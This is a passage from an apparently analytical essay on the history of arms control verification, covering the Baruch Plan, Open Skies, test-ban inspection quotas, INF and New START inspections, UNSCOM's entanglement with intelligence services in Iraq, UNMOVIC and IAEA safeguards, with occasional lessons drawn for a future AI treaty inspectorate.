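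The order of events favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Until then it would release its knowledge in stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, under which Washington would have had to disarm before it could check anything. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, his draft convention would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months. Two committees under the Security Council would have handled scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would have applied to both.

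Soviet archives show how Moscow came to accept inspection in principle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of October 1946 in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The concession answered the American criticism while keeping the inspectors subject to the Soviet veto.

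The Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported Gromyko's objection that removing the veto violated the Charter. The vote itself was a better argument for keeping the veto, because Moscow had one ally among the other eleven members, and an Authority with a similar membership could have outvoted it on where to send inspectors, whom to license and whom to punish.

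That fear was reasonable, but Stalin was also hiding a crash programme to build a bomb, which he had ordered in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans were not wholly sincere either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and that some officials valued the talks mainly because Moscow would get the blame if they failed. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build their own, though they needed only four. On his estimate, a failed negotiation seemed to carry little risk.

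Real spying made matters worse. Soviet agents had taken about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project during the war, according to American Heritage's *But On The Other Hand…* (2025). A spy scandal early in 1946 hardened American opinion while the plan was being drafted.

A less ambitious authority would probably have failed too, because neither leader wanted to give up the bomb. Later Soviet offers show that Moscow cared most about who would have the final say. A chronology from the Eisenhower Library, put online by the advocacy group ICAAD, records a Soviet proposal of June 1947 for a control commission with limited inspection rights, subject to the veto. By January 1952 Moscow would accept a ban and controls at the same time, rather than insisting that the ban come first, but it still wanted limits on interference by the controllers.

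### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them without restriction, an arrangement that needed no international authority.

The American diplomat Bohlen (1955) recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* that when Eisenhower explained the idea to the Soviet leaders that evening, Nikita Khrushchev was polite but completely opposed. Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence service already had, while armaments stayed as they were or even grew. Eisenhower remarked to Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev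 agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

Aerial inspection could serve both reassurance and espionage, because a photograph showing that no bombers are massing for an attack also shows where the bombers are parked. Khrushchev had good grounds for his charge of espionage. According to the abstract of *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, Eisenhower meant partly to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and partly to get past Soviet secrecy. He reportedly admitted later that he had known Moscow would refuse. The proposed exchange also favored Washington, because Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about American geography and industry from published maps and trade journals.

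Khrushchev had a weakness to hide, much like the British Admiralty in 1932, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than American analysts believed. He cannot have been covering up a violation, since there was no agreement yet to violate. In 1956 the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission, and their photographs helped expose the analysts' error.

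Moscow was willing to admit foreign observers at fixed posts. Its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed placing them at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. They would notice an army on the move but would learn much less about the interior than they could from the air. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, over Soviet opposition, to give priority to both plans. Bulganin declined aerial inspection again the following February. In 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* complained that the Soviets had at first accepted aerial photography as a remote part of disarmament but now said it had nothing to do with disarmament.

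In 1992 Russia signed a treaty allowing unarmed observation flights over its whole territory. By then American satellites had been photographing that territory for three decades, so the flights would reveal much less than they once would have. The Cold War had also ended, and it is hard to separate the effects of these two changes on Russia's decision to sign.

### Three inspections or seven

When talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958, some tests could not be reliably identified from a distance. Distant stations could detect tests in the air from fallout and sound. But underground tests shake the ground as earthquakes do, and seismologists could not always tell a small test from a small earthquake. In such cases, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for signs of an explosion, such as radioactive debris.

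The gap widened in 1959, when American scientists pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, says the technique was real, but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the evasion would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

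By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. An example with invented figures shows why science could not settle the choice. Suppose 70 tremors a year in the Soviet Union could be either earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 10 per cent chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 37 and 68 per cent. Seven inspections are clearly better against a series of tests, but neither number is likely to catch a single test unless inspectors can pick out the most suspicious tremors. The rules for choosing sites therefore mattered at least as much as the quota.

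The two sides also disagreed about those rules, including how large an area a team could search, who would belong to it, and how many automatic seismic stations Soviet territory should have. They had quarrelled over the staff of the control organisation as well. In 1961 Moscow demanded that three administrators run it, one Western, one Soviet and one neutral, who could act only unanimously. This would have protected the Soviet Union from a hostile majority, as the veto did in 1946, and let Moscow block an inspection of the Soviet Union.

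Khrushchev said that inspectors would spy, and an inspector in a closed region could have picked up something useful. But fear of espionage explains his reluctance to admit any inspectors better than it explains why he accepted three visits a year but not seven. A misunderstanding explains part of that refusal. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had indicated that a number close to three would be enough, though the Americans denied this. In April 1963 he told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and then looked foolish when Washington asked for more. President Kennedy also needed a number that the Senate would accept.

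The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could monitor the other from outside. But it left out underground tests, and both sides continued those until the early 1990s.

### The INF Treaty

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, were verified by satellites and presumably spies, without on-site inspections. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

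The baseline inspections began in the summer of 1988, when American teams visited well over a hundred Soviet sites and Soviet teams visited about thirty American ones to check the numbers each government had declared. After that, each side could make short-notice visits to declared sites, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country and named the site after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the team there.

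The most intrusive measure was permanent monitoring at one factory gate in each country. The plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked similar, so satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. The inspectors stayed at the gate, where they could check what came out without seeing how the factory made it. Even so, Washington and Moscow quarrelled in early 1990 over the use of an American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, and some missiles left unscanned before the two sides settled the rules.

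Moscow accepted in 1987 the kind of inspection it had called espionage in 1955, and the change of Soviet leader fits the timing better than improved satellites or the military balance. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military, and treated openness as a way to persuade the West that he meant it. In 1986 his government agreed to inspections of military exercises in Europe with no right of refusal, and it let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. Better satellites had reduced the number of secrets that inspectors could give away, but good satellites had existed for well over a decade by 1987. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, which gave Moscow a reason to want a treaty, but the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in late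 1983.

Opposition on the American side, rather than leadership, explains the form the inspections took. Washington had demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time, and many people on both sides assumed that Moscow would never agree. In 1987 Gorbachev's government indicated that it would. American officials then faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors arriving at short notice at any weapons plant or intelligence facility in the United States. Intelligence agencies, arms manufacturers and the allies hosting the missiles objected. There were also doubts about whether the Constitution allowed such searches of private property. In August 1987 Washington withdrew the demand and settled for inspections of declared sites.

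The administration gave a respectable public reason. An earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to count missiles, but under a complete ban a single missile anywhere would prove a violation. The argument was sound, but inspectors would still need to look for hidden missiles, which was the purpose of the original demand. Washington was not planning to cheat, but when it considered being inspected itself, it raised much the same objection as Khrushchev had.

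The reversal also shows that a bold offer reveals little about the government that makes it, because a state that expects a refusal can safely propose any amount of inspection. The Americans learned how much inspection they could tolerate only when they had to plan for Soviet visitors.

Baker draws a more hopeful lesson from the sequence, arguing that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The two governments tried inspection on intermediate-range missiles before the 1991 START treaty extended it to long-range ones, where they had more at stake. Each eventually told the other where its nuclear bases were. Experience probably helped, since officials could point to years of visits that had done no obvious harm. But the Soviet Union collapsed in the same period, and a weakened Russia had other reasons to cooperate.

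### New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts removed its nose cone and let them count the warheads, which remained under covers. This was a simple form of the managed access that the chemical weapons treaty also allows. New START did not restore the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, which had ended in 2009. Moscow had come to regard that monitoring as one-sided because Russia no longer had an equivalent post in the United States.

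The two sides carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred inspectors from its sites. It argued that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors out of the United States, which Washington denied. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Washington responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two sides had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

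Putin gave a reason close to the old charge of espionage. He said Ukrainian drones had struck bases for Russia's long-range bombers with help from NATO specialists, and now the West wanted to inspect such bases. This is a weak explanation for the suspension, although a state at war can reasonably worry that inspectors will notice how the guards work or where aircraft stand. Washington had known where the bases were for decades and could photograph them at will, and Russia had stopped the inspections four months before the first of these strikes. In the same speech, Putin complained that the West was trying to defeat Russia strategically. Neither the design of the inspections nor the quality of satellites had worsened since 2011, so relations between the governments are the most likely explanation.

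While the inspections lasted, they seem to have worked. Baker finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems, which detected every known attempt at a serious violation, though this finding can only cover cheating that was eventually discovered. Inspectors also do not deserve all the credit. When Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, inspections under that treaty had been over for thirteen years, so it must have relied on its own intelligence. Verification gave Washington evidence but no way to make Russia comply, and the United States left the treaty over the missile in 2019.

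Washington and Moscow accepted only bilateral inspections in these treaties, with no international staff. Each side sent its own officials, so neither had to wonder whom an inspector really worked for or whether a hostile majority would direct the visits. Each could also retaliate in kind. If Soviet guards had shut the Americans out of Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors in Utah could have expected the same treatment. An international body could not threaten a host in this way, although its members might.

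Bilateral inspection also depends on the relationship between the two governments. When Russia stopped admitting American inspectors, nobody else had the authority to inspect in their place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Such equipment can keep collecting data while the governments are not speaking, if the host leaves it on.

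## The Iraq inspections of the 1990s and the use of inspectors for intelligence

Unlike INF Treaty inspectors, who openly worked for the other side, the inspectors sent to Iraq from 1991 officially worked for the United Nations, although governments lent most of them. Iraq had agreed to admit them only after losing a war. American intelligence services used some of the inspectors, and the equipment they installed, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. Reporters and participants have described the case in unusual detail, so any government that wanted to keep AI inspectors out could cite it.

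### The mandate and the staff

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq complied. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Inspectors could enter any site, declared or not, without notice. They could also copy documents, interview staff, take samples, install cameras and fly over the country. Iraq called this an infringement of its sovereignty and accepted the terms in May 1991 only under an implicit threat of more fighting.

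The Council set broad policy and left UNSCOM to carry it out with its own money, according to The Washington Institute, an American think tank. In practice the executive chairman ran UNSCOM. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, held the post until Richard Butler, an Australian, replaced him in 1997.

Scott Ritter, a former American chief inspector, described how inspection teams were staffed in Ritter and Sutterlin's *Yale-UN Oral History* (1998), an interview he gave two months after resigning. Governments nominated experts, who trained together in Bahrain and went into Iraq as a team. Each agreed in writing not to report home without the chairman's permission. Ritter said that these inspectors briefed their governments privately anyway, and that Ekeus tried to keep some control by approving certain contacts in advance. Americans and Britons held most of the important posts, because their governments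 had the most experts and were the most willing to lend them.

Ritter had been an intelligence officer in the US Marines. The UN paid him until early 1994, but new hiring rules then prevented it from rehiring him, and the Pentagon paid him from July 1995. But a government salary did not always make someone less independent. Ekeus was still a Swedish ambassador, and Ritter thought he could defy both Washington and the UN Secretary-General because he could go home whenever he liked. Butler wanted a permanent UN post and, in Ritter's view, gave way to anyone who could affect his chances. Ritter was hardly neutral about Butler by then, but the comparison suggests that it matters which state lends the person, since Sweden had little use for Iraqi military secrets.

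### Why the inspectors needed intelligence

Iraq began hiding weapons programmes as soon as it had promised to give them up. Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) describes how, in 1991, the commander of a military base refused to let a team of inspectors in but allowed them to climb a water tower. From there they saw trucks leaving by the back gate. They chased the trucks and, despite warning shots, photographed the cargo, which turned out to be giant magnets for enriching uranium. That September another team found plans for a nuclear weapon in a government building in Baghdad. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in the car park for four days and let them leave with their photographs after the United States threatened force.

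In July 1992 an UNSCOM team surrounded Iraq's Agriculture Ministry, believing it held an archive of weapons papers. Iraq refused to let the inspectors in, crowds attacked their cars, and a man tried to stab one of them through a window. The Security Council did nothing to force Iraq to admit them. When inspectors entered weeks later, they found no documents. In the Frontline interview *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter called this the point at which UNSCOM had to change its methods. It could reach a site quickly but could not count on anyone to get it inside, so it needed to learn how Iraq moved things around.

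UNSCOM had no satellites or spy planes and relied on members that had them. From August 1991 the United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, at its own expense, over targets that UNSCOM chose. The film went to Washington, where analysts studied it and sent prints and written reports to New York. In Bahrain the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway, which briefed teams before they entered Iraq and debriefed them when they came out. The debriefings went to the four capitals, whose analysts sent conclusions back to UNSCOM. UNSCOM therefore exchanged information with intelligence services almost from the start. The Iraqis knew this, since their embassy stood across a lagoon from Gateway.

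Israel's help was more sensitive. In the early 1990s it gave information on Iraq to Washington, expecting the Americans to pass it on. But Ritter told Sutterlin that American rules prohibited sharing another country's intelligence unless Washington could confirm it from its own sources, so the material piled up there. Ritter wanted to go to the Israelis directly. Ekeus hesitated, saying, "If this gets out, we're dead," but agreed in 1994. From July 1995 Ritter took U-2 film to Israel, with American permission, so that analysts there could help interpret it, which also let Israel see American photographs of an enemy country.

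The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. David Kay, who led the nuclear teams of 1991, told Frontline that he doubted he would have found anything without such intelligence.

The inspectors' own patient work also mattered. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, when UNSCOM pieced together evidence of one. That August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had helped to run the concealment, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then suggested that Ekeus stop on his way to the airfield at a chicken farm, where he found boxes containing more than a million pages of weapons documents, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* recounts. UNSCOM later blew up Al Hakam, a plant that had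 made anthrax.

In *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham*, Mathews (2004) judges that between 1991 and 1998 the inspectors found and eliminated most, if not all, of Iraq's unconventional weapons and the factories that made them. They also traced secret deals with more than 500 companies in over 40 countries. UNSCOM did this on $25 million to $30 million a year.

### The scanners

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was investigating the people who hid Iraq's weapons. Saddam had assigned the hiding to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected him and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both tasks. Anyone who listened for orders to move a missile part would also hear where Saddam was going. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this early in 1997. The overlap resembles what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, except that Iraq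 had created it by giving both tasks to the same guards.

Ritter proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, by Klevnas, reposted the Washington Post's account of what followed, which drew on American and UN officials. Inspectors recorded coded radio traffic and hand-delivered the tapes to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The transcripts came back too late to help a team at a site's gate, but they showed how Iraqi officials warned sites that inspectors were coming and told them what to hide.

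In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. It replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency, and it allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Washington said that it passed on everything relevant to the search for weapons. It kept the rest, including material that might help it to destabilise Saddam's government, though officials claimed this material had proved of little value. UNSCOM had received complete transcripts from the Israelis but received only extracts from the Americans. Its officials grew so suspicious that Washington once invited them to the agency's headquarters to look at the raw material.

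Washington's motives for the takeover remain in dispute. American officials said they acted because Iraqi soldiers might kill an inspector caught with a scanner. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to control the intelligence collected. Both explanations could be true. After March 1998, UNSCOM could no longer tell what its own operation was collecting.

### The camera relays

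In another operation, the United States used UNSCOM's monitoring system to spy on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's approval or knowledge, as Gellman (1999) revealed in the Washington Post. UNSCOM had installed video cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, and its monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first inspectors had to drive out and collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The technicians who built and maintained the stations were on loan from the United States. They were intelligence operatives, at least two of them from the CIA's clandestine service, and they hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

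Microwave beams run in narrow lines between hilltops, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them. The relays gave the Americans towers in the right places to do it. The Americans heard mostly ordinary military traffic, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

Washington told neither Ekeus nor Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that he could keep UNSCOM's headquarters from interfering. An American official explained that the agencies had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might stop cooperating. They had considered the risk of discrediting international inspection and accepted it because they thought discovery unlikely. They would get all of the intelligence, but if the operation were discovered, much of the damage would fall on the UN and on whoever next tried to persuade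 a government to admit inspectors. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with any member that had a strong intelligence service, even if that member sincerely supported the inspectorate's purpose.

The secret was poorly kept. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed odd transmissions and reported that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's offices. British intelligence intercepted his report and in May 1997 asked the National Security Agency to explain, but the agency did not.

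### Denials and disputes

Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents that described the operation. A week before he published, a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM as useful only to Saddam's propaganda. When Gellman asked about the relays, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat a flat denial. Ekeus first told Gellman that the story could not be true, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have found the antennas. By April 1999, Ekeus had told Frontline that the operation was wrong and showed a fatal lack of judgement. No official document has confirmed the operation, but Gellman's account is detailed and Washington did not rebut it.

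Butler had issued his own denial in January, when the first stories about the scanners appeared. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that he answered "Absolutely not!" when asked whether his team were spies or had helped spies. He could say this honestly because he regarded the scanners as disarmament work and nobody had told him about the relays. According to associates whom Gellman quoted, Butler said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

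*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials described the extra intelligence they admitted collecting as a byproduct of the search for weapons, and rejected the charge that Washington and UNSCOM had worked together to overthrow Saddam. The officials also pointed out, according to the Arms Control Association, that UN resolutions had asked members to help with intelligence, and they blamed Iraq for having the same people guard the president and the weapons. This is a reasonable defence of the use of scanners before March 1998, but not of the relays, which served no UNSCOM purpose.

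Ritter insisted that the UN had run the surveillance until the American takeover. In a press report that the Global Policy Forum republished, he said that if his team learned anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But a few months earlier he had conceded to Sutterlin that the American, British and Israeli governments had received information about the Special Republican Guard that had nothing to do with weapons, because he worked on it with their analysts. He also conceded that it would have been valuable to them. Ekeus had authorised these exchanges, so Iraqi military secrets were reaching foreign governments with approval even while UNSCOM was in charge.

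Other charges by Ritter have less support. He claimed that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims. He also believed that the Americans used his findings to choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998, because the bombs hit sleeping quarters at a barracks that only his team had visited. Butler strongly doubted this, since the Pentagon had many other sources. Reports also conflict on what UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan knew about the eavesdropping. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* cited one report that he held convincing evidence of it and another that he had told his staff he knew nothing of it.

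### Why the inspections ended

The public learned of the spying only after Iraq had stopped the inspections. Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in the autumn of 1997, calling them spies, and early in 1998 it closed the presidential palaces. Annan negotiated a compromise in February. On 5 August Iraq suspended inspections, and on 31 October it also stopped the monitoring of known sites (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Blocks UNSCOM Monitoring; Security Council Calls for Review*). On 16 December, after reporting that Iraq had broken its promises, Butler withdrew his staff, and American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and the first stories about the scanners came out three weeks later.

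The disclosures therefore cannot explain why Iraq shut the inspectors out, though Iraq's suspicions might. Iraqi officials had begun using code words on the radio, so they may well have guessed that someone was listening. But they also had other reasons to stop cooperating. Resolution 687 had offered to end sanctions if Iraq disarmed, but in March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone, even if Iraq disarmed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies only while it has something to lose by cheating, and Albright had taken away most of what Iraq had to lose.

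Iraq could also see that refusing to cooperate would have few consequences. Kay dated the split in the Security Council to 1994. France and China wanted Iraqi contracts, and Iraq owed Russia billions for weapons. The United States was no longer eager for confrontation either. *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections* (Gellman, 1998) reported that the Clinton administration had secretly spent months discouraging UNSCOM from making surprise visits because it wanted to avoid a new crisis. Ritter resigned over this, months before he made any accusations against the CIA.

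The witnesses in Frontline's *who killed unscom?* disagree about the main cause of UNSCOM's collapse. Kay blamed Iraq, then the Security Council. Ritter answered that UNSCOM had survived seven years of the same Iraqi behavior, and he blamed American policy and Butler's deference to it. Gellman thought that the rival agendas of the states supplying intelligence had weakened UNSCOM from within. Ritter has a point about timing, since Iraq's behavior cannot explain the change if it was constant, while the sanctions policy and the mood of the Council did change between 1994 and 1998.

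The affair did more damage later, when the Council was deciding what should replace the inspections. It gave France, Russia and China a strong argument against sending UNSCOM back. The bombing also gave them one, because the Council had not approved it and it followed directly from a report by UNSCOM's chairman. The two events came within three months of each other, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

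Much the same happened in Kosovo. In October 1998 Yugoslavia agreed to admit unarmed observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to check whether its forces were keeping a ceasefire with Albanian guerrillas. The Kosovo Verification Mission, led by the American diplomat William Walker, left in March 1999, days before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. A year later the Sunday Times reported that some of the observers had been CIA officers who advised the guerrillas and gave them communications equipment. Walker said that the CIA could have placed people in the mission but that nobody had told him. The evidence is weaker than for Iraq because it rests largely on one newspaper's sources. If the report is right, Kosovo was in one respect worse than Iraq, because those observers were helping one of the parties to the ceasefire they were there to check.

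### UNMOVIC

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained on Resolution 1284, which created it. The resolution offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation, which partly restored the reward that Albright had removed. It also gave the Council more control over the commission's chairman.

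Under the new rules, inspectors were international civil servants from as wide a range of countries as possible. The UN paid them, and its Charter prohibited them from taking instructions from any government. The new chairman, Hans Blix, a Swede who had led the IAEA, also changed how UNMOVIC handled intelligence. Governments could give it tips about where to look, but it would share nothing in return beyond its reports to the Council. One retired Canadian intelligence official received the tips, and few other people saw them. This ended the Gateway arrangement, in which inspectors were debriefed in exchange for intelligence.

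Blix acknowledged that even with these rules he could not rule out spies on his team, and said he would order them off, according to a Reuters report that the Institute for Public Accuracy quoted. An employment contract cannot stop an engineer from talking to old colleagues. It would not have stopped the camera relays, since UNSCOM's chairman had not agreed to those either. To prevent a repeat, UNMOVIC would have had to build or examine its own equipment.

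Mathews drew the opposite lesson about the flow of intelligence. She wanted inspectors and intelligence agencies to communicate regularly in both directions, with protection against misuse by the supplying governments as well as the target. The agencies could then learn whether their tips were accurate. Her concern is fair, because an agency that never hears that its informant was wrong will keep trusting him. But the two-way exchange made UNSCOM useful for espionage, and she did not explain how to protect it. If governments read them, reports to the whole Council can provide some of the same feedback, as UNMOVIC's did.

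The reforms did not get inspectors into Iraq. *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (Nextgov, August 2000) reported that there had been no inspections since 1998, and there were none for another two years. In November 2002, with American forces gathering for an invasion, the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which ordered Iraq to admit the inspectors immediately, and Iraq did. Robert Kelley, then a senior member of the IAEA's team, writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that the Iraqis saw full cooperation as their last chance to prevent a war.

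Kelley adds that a very large share of the new inspectors came from the American military and nuclear weapons laboratories. Iraq, which had expelled Americans as spies in 1997, now opened its files to them. The threat of invasion explains this much better than the new employment contracts do, although the contracts may have made it easier for Iraq to give in and for France and Russia to press it to do so. Nobody can make such a threat against China or the United States. Either government would admit inspectors only if it thought the arrangement safe enough to accept freely, so protections that made little difference in Iraq might matter a great deal in those countries.

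Between November 2002 and March 2003 UNMOVIC made more than 700 inspections. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it found missiles that flew slightly further than the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq had destroyed about 70 of them when the invasion began. The IAEA's team took only hours to show that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Kelley says that American agencies had supplied solid intelligence in 1991 but by now supplied none, and that policy makers in Washington ignored what the inspectors reported. Since the war went ahead even though the inspectors were nearly right, a government deciding whether to open its laboratories might conclude that a favourable report offers little protection against a rival that has already made up its mind.

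### Was Iraq's complaint a pretext?

Iraq said throughout the 1990s that the inspectors were spies. In 1991 this accusation was mostly a pretext, because Iraq was hiding whole weapons programmes and had planned the concealment even as it accepted the Council's terms. But the accusation already had some truth in it. Gellman reports that during one of the first inspections, the American team leaders sent their findings directly to Washington until Ekeus stopped them.

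Over the next seven years the charge became more accurate, while Iraq had less to hide. The serious eavesdropping began in 1996. American investigators established after the 2003 invasion that most of the weapons were gone by then. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, led the later part of that search and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Yet in 1998 Ritter was certain that Iraq still held a large part of its arsenal, and he took the armed guards who stopped him as proof. In 2000 the CIA thought Iraq might have as many as 6,000 hidden chemical weapons.

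They misread the obstruction because Iraq would have blocked the same sites whether or not it was hiding weapons. Those sites held the offices and guards that kept Saddam alive, and several of the governments receiving reports on those guards wanted him dead or overthrown. When Sutterlin read out Iraq's list of complaints, which included inspectors studying military maps, codes and communications networks, Ritter said that he had done all of it and more. He had been looking for weapons, but the duty roster of the presidential guard would have been just as useful to an assassin, and an Iraqi general watching him copy it could not have known why he wanted it.

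UNSCOM did try managed access. In 1996 Ekeus agreed special procedures for sensitive sites, which the United States criticised as a concession. In March 1998 Ritter agreed to stay out of the defence minister's office and to send only three inspectors to another part of the ministry. Iraq still blocked many visits, but its refusals were weak evidence of guilt, because it had reason to doubt that the protections would work. Covering a desk or limiting a team to three people could not prevent eavesdropping through an antenna in the camera relay outside. The Independent's *Iraq* also reported that UN sources privately admitted they could not guarantee that what they learned about Iraqi commanders would not reach Israel through the Americans.

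## The nuclear agency and intelligence supplied by its members

The IAEA, founded in 1957, usually inspects countries that have let it in by treaty, whereas UNSCOM could enter any building in Iraq because Iraq had lost a war. The IAEA's inspectors are also international civil servants, so it is the closer model for a body that Washington and Beijing might join freely. Its inspectors at first worked mainly from what each government declared. Since 1991 they have also used intelligence from member states to look for what governments leave out, and both North Korea and Iran have cited this as a reason to refuse them.

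### Inspection by consent

The non-proliferation treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972, INFCIRC/153, contains the standard terms. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure the material to check those accounts.

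The host state can reject individual inspectors. The director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also withdraw its acceptance later. Repeated refusals go to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, but only if they impede inspections. A government can therefore refuse every American, for example, as long as the agency has enough other inspectors to send.

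On routine visits, inspectors may look at the accounts but may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the government have agreed in advance. They usually give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others, though they can make some visits unannounced. They may spend at most a sixth of a working year, or 50 inspector-days, at a reactor. Officials of the host country may accompany them throughout.

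The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must read the drawings on the government's premises and leave them there. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, but it can give the board specific information when the work requires it. Staff had a duty of secrecy even before the treaty. Older rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, let them disclose what they learned only to the director general and to colleagues he authorised.

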